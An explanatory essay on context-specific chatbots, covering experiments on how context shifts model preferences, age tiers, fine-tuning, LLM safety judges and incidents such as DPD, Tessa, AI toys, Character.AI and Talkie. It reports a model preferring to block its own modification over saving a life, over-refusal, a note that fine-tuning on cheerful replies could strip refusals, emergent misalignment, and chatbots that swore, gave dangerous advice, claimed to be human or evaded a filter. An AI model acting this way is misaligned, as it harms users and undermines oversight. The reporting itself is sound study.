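Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this with small changes of context in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They gave five language models a series of choices between two options. In one condition, the model received only the question. In the others, it had to choose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They did not tell the model to pretend to be someone else. One line at the top of the prompt described the task, and another after the options reminded the model of it. The model then reasoned briefly and picked an option.

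In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country had "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, which country was more democratic and which had a higher life expectancy, had more factual answers. Each model answered 126,000 prompts.

The researchers then compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, making 300 comparisons. The model's choices differed significantly in 37% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, with 15.

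Any change to a prompt might have some effect, so the researchers also tested changes that shouldn't matter, using Llama-3.3-70B. For this model, the writing task had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning did so in 10%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, did so in 5%. About 5% of comparisons would appear significant by chance alone, so temperature had no detectable effect.

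In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a particular region, receiving a million dollars, saving 100 elephants or stopping the AI's own shutdown. The overall ranking barely changed between contexts, with an average agreement of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means two identical rankings. For example, all the models ranked a nuclear war as worse than a debt, whether they were writing for a newspaper or for Reddit.

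The finer judgements were much less stable. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, also varied. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was about two and a half times the lowest. The dollar value that a model put on a human life could nearly double between contexts.

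When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing modification of the AI above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts.

### Easy to adapt, hard to vouch for

These results are encouraging for a deployer, because two lines about a writing task were enough to change the models' preferences, and a real system prompt can include far more detail about the audience and the product. The most sensitive model was also the most capable of the five, so more capable models may be easier to adapt, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

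The same results should concern anyone who tests a model in one context and uses it in another. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that evidence of safety in one setting gives only limited assurance about another. For example, a company might ask a model about the value of human lives without giving it a context, be satisfied with its answers, and then sell it as a tool for writing news, where its answers may differ.

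Testing a model without a stated context doesn't show how it will behave in a particular context. Given only the question, all five models ranked rich countries higher, relative to poorer ones, than they did on average across the contexts. Their reasoning was also more formal and more hedged.

Deployers also don't fully control how a context changes a model's behavior. Asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a Reddit post made it rank debts higher than it otherwise did, although the researchers hadn't asked for different views about money. Likewise, a comedy company's prompt for sharper jokes may also make the model more casual about something the company never mentioned.

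The experiments are limited evidence about chatbots' manners. All the prompts were in English, and choosing between France and Peru is different from saying something offensive to a French or Peruvian user. The models may also have been predicting what the reader of a Reddit post would expect, without any change in their underlying preferences. Whether their preferences changed hardly matters for manners, since a deployer mostly wants the model to predict correctly what its audience expects.

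In a smaller experiment, the researchers had nine models write freely on 100 topics in the five contexts, and scored the texts for emotion and personality. The ranking of the models changed with the context, but the models typically differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. Forced choices may therefore make a model look more changeable than its free writing does.

### Checking who the user is

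A developer can state in the prompt that an app is for doctors, but anyone can claim to be one, just as a propagandist can claim to be a novelist. The provider can sometimes verify such claims instead of relying on them.

OpenAI allows only organisations and users it has approved to use GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life-sciences version of its model that could help people do dangerous biological work. The model also has safeguards designed for biology, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI also began offering healthcare configurations of its models, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. Developers can use these without a special healthcare account, and so without OpenAI first confirming that their customers are doctors.

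Approval works for a few thousand laboratories, but it would be a laborious way to decide who may see crude jokes. Companies with many millions of users need a method that takes less work, and they increasingly rely on estimates of users' ages.

### A separate tier for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17, on top of those that protect everybody. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. According to OpenAI's release notes, the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, to help with dangerous activities, or to help a teenager conceal harm. If there is a credible risk, it should encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

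OpenAI applies these rules partly by predicting each user's age. Its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing the teen and adult tiers, shows that the prediction determines which tier a user gets by default. The tiers differ in advertising as well as in what the model may say. Adults on the cheaper plans may see advertisements, while teenagers currently see none.

Even an accurate estimator would misplace many people. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers and that the estimator is right about 90% of the teenagers and 90% of the adults. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any estimator:

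| | Placed in the teenage tier | Placed in the adult tier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 teenagers | 90 | 10 |
| 900 adults | 90 | 810 |

Half the people in the teenage tier would be adults. With a billion users, 90 million adults would get the rules for teenagers, and 10 million teenagers would get the rules for adults.

The company can treat fewer teenagers as adults if it accepts treating more adults as teenagers. If it thinks the first error is ten times as bad as the second, it should apply the teenage rules to anyone with more than a one in eleven chance of being a teenager. Age tiers can therefore bring back some of the blandness they are meant to remove, because such caution puts many adults under the teenage rules.

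Complaints may mislead a company about whether its chatbot more often mistakes adults for minors or minors for adults. An adult who is refused a violent scene for a novel has more reason to complain than a 15-year-old who gets the adult version. The company can let adults prove their age, but they would then have to submit a document or photograph to use the chatbot normally.

A single teenage tier is also crude, because it gives a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old the same rules, and a nine-year-old who gets past the age limit might receive them too. But it lets a company protect teenagers from sexual roleplay without forbidding it to adults, which one standard for all users can't do.

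OpenAI's estimate covers its own products. In an app that another company builds, the model may have no information about whether there is a separate end user, as OpenAI explained in its 2025 rules. The deployer then has to find out who its users are and decide what they may see. OpenAI has published teen safety policies that developers can use for this. It wrote them for gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely available model that checks content against any written policy a developer gives it.

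### Fine-tuning and its side effects

If a comedy company can't explain when a joke has gone on too long, it can still collect a few thousand jokes that end at the right moment and fine-tune a model on them. Fine-tuning can also correct habits that a prompt doesn't correct.

To reduce over-refusal, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,000 of their example replies, which cover both the harmless and the harmful meaning of a request. They report that these models refused far fewer harmless requests, with no loss of overall safety or general language ability.

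The result shows that a developer doesn't always have to give up safety to get fewer refusals. But the researchers used the same process to generate the training and test requests, although people checked the test requests. A model could therefore do well partly by learning what this kind of request looks like. Real users, who write less neatly, might still get unnecessary refusals.

Other changes have had unintended side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an updated version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant the update to improve the length of replies, but its automated monitoring flagged more content than before. OpenAI didn't explain the connection, and a flag doesn't prove that a reply was harmful.

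Such surprises may occur because a model's safety training is shallow. Trhlik and colleagues cite research suggesting that the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text mainly changes its style and the first few words of its replies. If refusals depend heavily on those first words, a deployer could weaken them by training the model on harmless examples. For instance, a few thousand cheerful replies that all begin with "Sure!" might teach the model to start that way whatever the user asks, and it would then be unlikely to refuse.

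Narrow training can also change behaviour well outside the task. Models trained to write insecure code have expressed hostile and malicious views in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Similarly, a comedy company's model trained on cruel jokes could become cruel to a user who stops joking and says he is depressed. The company would need to test for that specifically, because checking the quality of the jokes wouldn't reveal it.

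If deployers only write prompts, they all use the same model, and the provider can test it once. Fine-tuning produces a new model each time. If 1,000 deployers each fine-tune a copy, the provider's original test results may not hold for any of the copies.

### Automated judges of appropriateness

Having people test all these versions is slow and expensive, so developers usually have another language model judge whether each request or reply is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this and found that its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

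The results also depend on what the judge counts as a failure. When the researchers gave credit for partial answers that avoided the risky part, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from about 88% to nearly 100%, so almost none of its failures were flat refusals.

A judge for context-specific chatbots has a harder task because it must apply the deployer's standard instead of its own. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can do this. They gave 13 models, including three trained specifically to judge safety, written policies on five kinds of sensitive content. In most of the tests, the models judged whether a user's request was safe, and the researchers found a similar pattern when the models judged replies.

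They first checked whether the judges could learn from an explanation. One set of 194 English requests used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, around when the judges' training data ended, so the words would often be unfamiliar to a judge. Adding an explanation improved the judges' scores by about 10% on average. The score combines the share of unsafe requests a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Irrelevant explanations did little to lower the scores.

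Explanations did not consistently help the judges with a second set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The judges gave the same verdict with or without an explanation on more than 70% of these requests. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the explanation never changed the correct answer and many judges could probably interpret the local terms already.

Next, the researchers changed the policy itself. One version classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another was so strict that it classified even a request for self-harm support resources as unsafe. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5% on average.

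The judges' results were also almost the same without any policy. This suggests that a judge that appears to follow an ordinary policy may instead be applying a similar one it learned in training. A company could write careful rules and get sensible verdicts without noticing that the rules had no effect.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. Given an absurd, invented policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, most judges applied it correctly to requests about sport. But some made mistakes when they had to call a truly dangerous request safe because it had nothing to do with sport. Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model, got between 15% and 45% of those requests wrong.

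The word "safe" seems to be part of the problem. When Alloula and colleagues rewrote the altered policies as rules for sorting requests into category 1 and category 2, without mentioning safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. The researchers conclude that the models understand the rules but have an internal boundary between safe and unsafe that is hard to move.

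This seems to conflict with how easily a writing task changed models' preferences. A likely explanation is that developers train models heavily on what is dangerous and much less on which country is more appealing. If so, a deployer can change a chatbot's tone and tastes with a short prompt but will struggle to change what it treats as unsafe. Over-refusal would then be one of the harder problems for a comedy company to fix, since the model may agree to act as a comedian and still treat sharp jokes as unsafe.

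Models also seem better at using facts about a situation than at adopting someone else's standard. When told the circumstances of a request, the models that Sun and colleagues tested usually reached the same verdict as most of the study's participants. The participants relied on their own sense of what was safe, which may have been close to what the models had learned. Applying a company's standard is harder when it differs from the usual one.

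Some of this rigidity is deliberate, or at least useful. A judge that would call anything safe on request would be easy to abuse, and developers may have trained the specialised judges to resist such instructions. A sensible person might also hesitate to apply a policy that treats every mention of self-harm as safe. The experiment would be more informative about ordinary deployers if the altered policies had resembled theirs, such as a comedy company's rule that insults are fine when the user has asked for them.

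Testing can still go seriously wrong if the judge looking for inappropriate replies applies its own standard. It would mark down the jokes the comedy company wanted from its fine-tuned model, and the company may respond by making its product blander. For a conservative religious school, the same judge might approve replies about alcohol or sex that the school had forbidden.

The usual comparison with human raters won't show which judges have this fault. Judges that followed one altered policy well tended to follow the other well too, but they weren't reliably the most accurate under the ordinary policy. A deployer with unusual norms would therefore have to write test cases on which its standard and the common one give different answers, and have people who know its audience decide the right answers.

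## The record of chatbots built for one purpose or audience

A chatbot that helps customers find their parcels has about as clear a role as a chatbot can have. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician who couldn't track a missing parcel, asked the delivery company DPD's chatbot for a poem criticising the firm, and it wrote one. When he asked it to swear, it replied "Fuck yeah!" and promised to be as helpful as possible (Fortune, 2024). The exchange went viral, and DPD disabled the AI part of the chatbot.

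DPD blamed an error after a system update the day before. The update could have removed an instruction, changed the model or exposed an existing weakness.

The chatbot wrote the poem Beauchamp asked for, and people shared it because a delivery company's own chatbot was insulting the company. The same poem from a comedy app would have drawn little attention. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists damage to the company's reputation as the harm. Giving a chatbot a narrow role can therefore make it easier for users to get embarrassing replies, because more replies are out of place.

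Virgin Money's chatbot had the opposite fault and objected to harmless language. It scolded a customer for typing "virgin", part of the bank's own name, and the bank apologised (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). Most general-purpose chatbots would have understood the customer. Although the bank's chatbot was specialised, its rule against rude words didn't suit the only bank it served.

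In 2024 reporters found a different kind of failure in New York City's chatbot for business owners. It told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The reply was polite, so making the chatbot more polite wouldn't have prevented the error. Air Canada's chatbot similarly described a policy that didn't exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statements, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

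### Tessa and the unannounced upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the public a chatbot called Tessa for people at risk of eating disorders. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that NEDA took Tessa offline in 2023, less than a week after announcing that it would close its human-staffed helpline. *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* (CBS News) reported that Tessa had been advising users to count calories and eat less than they burned. Many general-purpose chatbots would give a healthy adult the same advice, but it was dangerous for the people Tessa was meant to serve.

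The chatbot's designers had foreseen this risk. WYSU (2023) reported that the version they studied could only choose from a limited number of prewritten replies, because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a generative AI feature that composed new answers to users' questions. Its chief executive told Michigan Public (2023) that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would have refused. Gizmodo noted that NEDA kept insisting Tessa wasn't AI, which fits the charity's claim that it didn't know.

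NEDA's chatbot had a clear purpose and a known audience, and the charity's experts had approved every sentence. Those protections failed when a supplier changed the underlying software. The charity seems to have had no test that would have caught the change, even though asking an eating-disorder chatbot about losing weight is an obvious check.

Some of the anger at Tessa was about it replacing NEDA's helpline staff and had little to do with its replies. NEDA decided to close the helpline after the staff voted to unionise, so many people already disliked the chatbot.

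### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025 Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, an online shooting game popular with children. Players could speak to him, and a language model wrote his replies, which were spoken in a synthetic version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Within hours, players had got him to swear and use a homophobic slur. Epic said it fixed the problem within half an hour of the incident.

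Players expect a villain to threaten and belittle them, so Vader could say things that would cause a scandal if a bank's chatbot said them. But the role didn't cover the slur, which insulted people outside the game, or the swearing, since Vader doesn't swear in the films. The model had followed the players' lead instead of the character's habits, as Grok followed users' lead when it was instructed to match the tone of a thread. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected on labor grounds, saying that Epic had replaced performers' work without bargaining over it.

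### Three toys and one teddy bear

Toys offer a better comparison because testers have put similar questions to several products made for the same audience. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund bought four AI toys but could fully test only three. These were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to Musk's chatbot.

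| Toy | Age setting | Dangerous household objects | Adult subjects in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok | Yes, set to 5 in the tests | Said where to find plastic bags | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Yes, set to 5 in the tests | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Could not hold a long conversation |
| Kumma | None | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex explicitly |

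When the testers ran Kumma on a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to strike a match and then blow it out "like a birthday candle". On its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was fairly cautious about adult subjects at first, usually offering a little information and then changing the subject. But in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and introduced some the testers hadn't mentioned, including roleplay between teachers and students.

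The testers asked leading questions that few small children would ask. But a child could still stumble on an adult word, and Kumma tended to elaborate on such words instead of dropping them. Murray and colleagues quote OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Miko 3 avoided this partly because it retained almost nothing between prompts. That made it a duller companion but had much the same effect as the five-turn limit Microsoft put on Sydney.

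The toymakers' own safeguards probably explain why Kumma did so much worse. The intended audience and the model can't easily explain it, because all four toys were for children and at least three appeared to rely partly on OpenAI's models. Curio and Miko had parents set the child's age, and both toys had stock ways of referring difficult questions to an adult. Even so, when a *New York Times* reporter's friend pressed another Curio toy harder, it said where to find bleach and guns.

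OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let toymakers use its models in products for children that young. After the tests, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and made changes after an internal safety audit. The bear was back on sale by the end of the month, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to aggregoctt's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

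A company could therefore fix the faults within a few weeks of somebody pointing them out, but other companies repeated them. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers. A stuffed panda listed ten places to look for knives. The two toys' filters again became less reliable as conversations went on.

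The toys were also asked questions on which parents disagree, and no safety filter can settle those. When a tester posing as a five-year-old asked whether the events in the Bible really happened, Miko 3 answered that the stories were "a mix of history and imagination". Some parents would approve of that answer and others would be furious. Even a toy made only for children has to serve both religious and secular families, with children anywhere from 3 to 12 years old. A company can avoid the argument by having the toy refer such questions to a parent, as Miko 3 did when a tester asked whether God is real.

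### Friends instead of staff

Miko 3's maker advertises the robot as a child's new best friend. When a tester asked it how it would feel if he left, it replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away". That reply suits the robot's advertised role, because friends say such things, but a parcel company's chatbot that said it would seem broken.

Companion chatbots need separate treatment because they follow the norms of friendship rather than service. A help desk should be polite, stick to its subject and let the customer go. A friend may tease, flirt, use pet names and bring up something from last month, but we also expect friends to notice when we're in trouble and not to keep us from seeing other people. Much of this depends on how a relationship develops, so a chatbot can be a bad friend even if no single reply would look shocking in a screenshot.

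The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted about 750,000 users within weeks. Then users published conversations in which it called lesbians disgusting and made contemptuous remarks about other minorities. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021.

Luda sounded like a real friend because it had learned from private messages. Scatter Lab had collected billions of them through another of its apps, which analysed couples' conversations, and Luda sometimes repeated personal details from them. The country's privacy regulator fined the company for using the messages without proper consent. People say things to a partner that they would never say to a stranger, including prejudiced things, and Luda talked to hundreds of thousands of strangers as if it already knew them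 that well.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, an American company, let users create characters and talk to those made by others. Each character was in effect a small context-specific deployment whose name, description and way of speaking a user had chosen.

A clear role sometimes made these chatbots worse. *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*, in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter Uncovered, reported that a "therapist" on the site insisted "I am real. I promise". The Spark, another of the Bureau's newsletters, described a "doctor" and a "therapist" that implied they were human. Some of the chatbots the reporter tested claimed medical qualifications, and one suggested meeting in person. A lonely user may not realize that such claims are part of the role, and California's disclosure rule is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

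In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued too. In October 2025, a week after the Bureau published its findings, the company announced that it would ban under-18s. It filed for bankruptcy a year later. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes one exchange in the court papers, in which a character who claimed to be 21 assured a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". After the site filtered one of the character's messages, he tried to continue in a private chat.

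An early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories. In December 2026 Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. The service was to continue, so the bankruptcy isn't evidence that adults had stopped wanting companion chatbots.

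### Talkie and the children who weren't supposed to be there

Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reported that Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, was rated 18+ in both Apple's and Google's stores. But its characters included Santa, Spider-Man and Elsa from *Frozen*, according to the Herald Sun. 凤凰网's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026) cites figures from the regulator Ofcom showing that about 3% of British children aged 8 to 14 visited Talkie in a single month.

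According to the same article, a 12-year-old girl asked a character called Max for the nastiest thing he could say. Max called her useless and said she would never amount to anything. When she told him he had made her cry, he apologised, praised her looks and said she belonged to him. These replies were unsuitable for a child, but they might have suited the audience on Talkie's label. An adult who asks for a roast may enjoy the insults, and a jealous lover is a stock figure in romantic fiction.

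Talkie's rules also prohibited humiliating minors and producing explicit sexual content. In November 2026 the Bureau and Australia's ABC News asked Apple about the app while investigating sexual and abusive messages to children, and Apple removed it worldwide. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the reports said that Talkie's characters had sent sexualised messages to minors. Apple had already removed Talkie in 2024 over user-created content, but MiniMax released a new version in 2025. The app remained on Google Play after the latest removal.

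An adult rating, a filter for adult characters or a setting like Grok's "spicy mode" works only if the company knows which users are adults. Companies have reasons not to check carefully. MiniMax's documents reportedly showed that people spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a small roleplay app with his wife, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that stronger age checks would drive users away. "If you just look for money, then you drop all guardrails," he said. The couple read flagged conversations themselves, which would be impossible for Talkie's company because the app has 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026).

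Some of the harm would remain even if every reply were polite and free of sexual language, because children can become attached to a chatbot. The Herald Sun described a primary school pupil who arrived in tears because his mother had deleted the chatbot app Talkie, and with it "his girlfriend".

### Specialised chatbots that worked

The scripted version of Tessa had a good record before Cass changed it. In a randomised trial published in 2022, 700 women at risk of an eating disorder either used it or joined a waiting list, and those who used it became less worried about their weight and shape. Its main safeguard was that it could only send prewritten replies. Those replies could still be clumsy when a user wrote something unexpected, but the chatbot couldn't give diet advice that nobody had written for it.

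Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a generative chatbot, Therabot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. About half used it for four weeks while the others waited for access. Symptoms improved more among those who used it. Staff monitored the conversations. They contacted participants 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and stepped in 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

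The count of 13 corrections is unusually valuable because hardly any company publishes such a number for a product that is working well. That is about one for every eight people who used Therabot. At that rate, a service with a million users would need more than 120,000 corrections every four weeks. Therabot's good results therefore depended on attention that a mass-market product would struggle to provide.

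In customer service, the best evidence comes from AI tools that suggest replies to human agents instead of talking to customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 support agents who used one. With the tool, agents resolved roughly 15% more problems an hour, and customers became less likely to ask for a manager. Agents could ignore bad suggestions, so an inappropriate reply, such as a poem calling the company the worst delivery firm in the world, would not have reached the customer.

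*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students learned more, and in less time, from a purpose-built tutor than from lessons in class. The researchers gave the tutor worked solutions, so it didn't have to find the answers itself. The trial shows that the tutor taught well, but it is weak evidence that the tutor would avoid inappropriate output, because students at one university working through set physics problems had little reason to provoke it.

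A chatbot on Pornhub's British site had a much more difficult audience. When people searched for sexual images of children, it warned them and directed them to help. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot*, an evaluation of the 18-month trial found that such searches fell, and that one warning was enough to stop further searches in 82% of the sessions where a warning appeared. The foundation, a British charity, helped create the chatbot, so it isn't neutral, and some people may have searched elsewhere. But the chatbot had only one message to deliver, and it doesn't seem to have caused a scandal, even though its audience had strong reasons to resent it.

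All of these products had at least one precaution besides their stated purpose (a narrow set of answers, human checks or prepared material), and most had more than one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their record is due to the stated purpose and how much to precautions that general-purpose chatbots mostly lack.

### What a list of failures leaves out

DPD said its chatbot had used AI for years before it swore. Those years got little coverage, because a chatbot that correctly reports a parcel's location isn't news. One rude poem in a million conversations would be a good record, but one in a few thousand would be more worrying. DPD didn't publish the number of conversations its chatbot had handled, and most companies don't either.

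Tessa's record has the same gap. Gizmodo reported that about 2,500 people had used the chatbot, but outsiders couldn't tell how many received the diet advice. The AI Incident Database lists the episode as a single incident, and its attached reports include VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). Counting the episode as one incident doesn't show how many people Tessa may have harmed.

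Tests by watchdogs do provide a rate of inappropriate replies, though not always a useful one. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American group that rates products for families, found more than a quarter of AI toys' replies to testers' questions unsuitable for children. Testers look for problems, so this figure doesn't measure how much of what these toys tell children at home is unsuitable.

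The successes are a biased sample too. Researchers who build a chatbot and run a trial tend to be careful, and they are more likely to publish if the trial goes well. A comparison of five famous failures with five published successes would mostly reflect what journalists and journal editors choose to publish.

A clean record is also weak evidence of a low failure rate unless many replies have been checked. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 replies still has about a 5% chance of giving 3,000 replies without a failure, so a company that checks 3,000 replies and finds no failures can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's graders flagged hateful content in 39 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. To show that its own chatbot did better, a bank would need to check about 7,700 replies and find no hateful content. It would need to check 30 million to rule out a failure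 rate above one in ten million.

### A study that could settle it

A company with a large general-purpose chatbot could run a proper comparison. Suppose it recruits people who want help writing comedy, and randomly gives each of them one of four versions of the same model:

| | Model has its usual instructions | Model has instructions for comedy |
|---|---|---|
| **User sees a general assistant** | Ordinary chatbot | Comedy manners without warning |
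| **User sees a comedy app** | Label alone | Full context-specific deployment |

Random assignment matters because people who choose a comedy app probably differ from other users. They may be harder to offend, or they may ask for riskier jokes. If the company compared its comedy app with its general chatbot without random assignment, it couldn't separate the effect of the app from the effect of these differences.

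The four versions also separate the effect on the model's replies from the effect on the user's expectations, which Leibo and colleagues' red and blue icons combine. If the label alone reduces complaints, people are judging the same replies more kindly. If the instructions reduce complaints even when users see no label, the replies have improved. A company could use this result to decide whether to spend money on separate apps or on better prompts.

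The researchers would count complaints per million conversations, with the same complaint button in every version. Reviewers would grade the severity of each complaint without knowing which version it came from. Otherwise, a comedy app that halved mild complaints but doubled racist jokes would look like an improvement.

Users don't complain about replies they enjoy, even if outsiders would hate them, so the reviewers should also read a random sample of conversations that drew no complaints. Some reviewers should belong to the groups the jokes are about. The researchers could also show strangers screenshots of the same replies, with and without the app's name, to test whether a label protects the company when a joke is shared outside the app.

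The researchers should also count needless refusals, because a chatbot that refuses every joke would receive few complaints about offensive ones. Reviewers could mark each refusal in the sample as reasonable or needless given that version's stated purpose. The researchers should record how many users give up and go elsewhere too, since an app might otherwise look safe because its riskiest users had switched to a competitor.

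The study would have to be large. If the ordinary chatbot drew 20 complaints per million conversations and the comedy app drew 10, the researchers would need about 2.4 million conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would expect about 47 complaints about the ordinary chatbot and 24 about the comedy app. A company with a billion users could manage a study of that size. For failures that occur once in ten million conversations, researchers would need about 470 million conversations with each version to detect a drop by half, and more if complaints came in clusters.

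The same design would work for a bank's help desk or a homework tutor, with different instructions and reviewers who know the audience. Companion chatbots would need a longer study, because a few weeks of complaints wouldn't show whether users were seeing less of their friends. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and ask about their sleep, their relationships and how they would feel if the chatbot disappeared. They would also have to verify that every participant was an adult before assigning anyone a flirtatious character.
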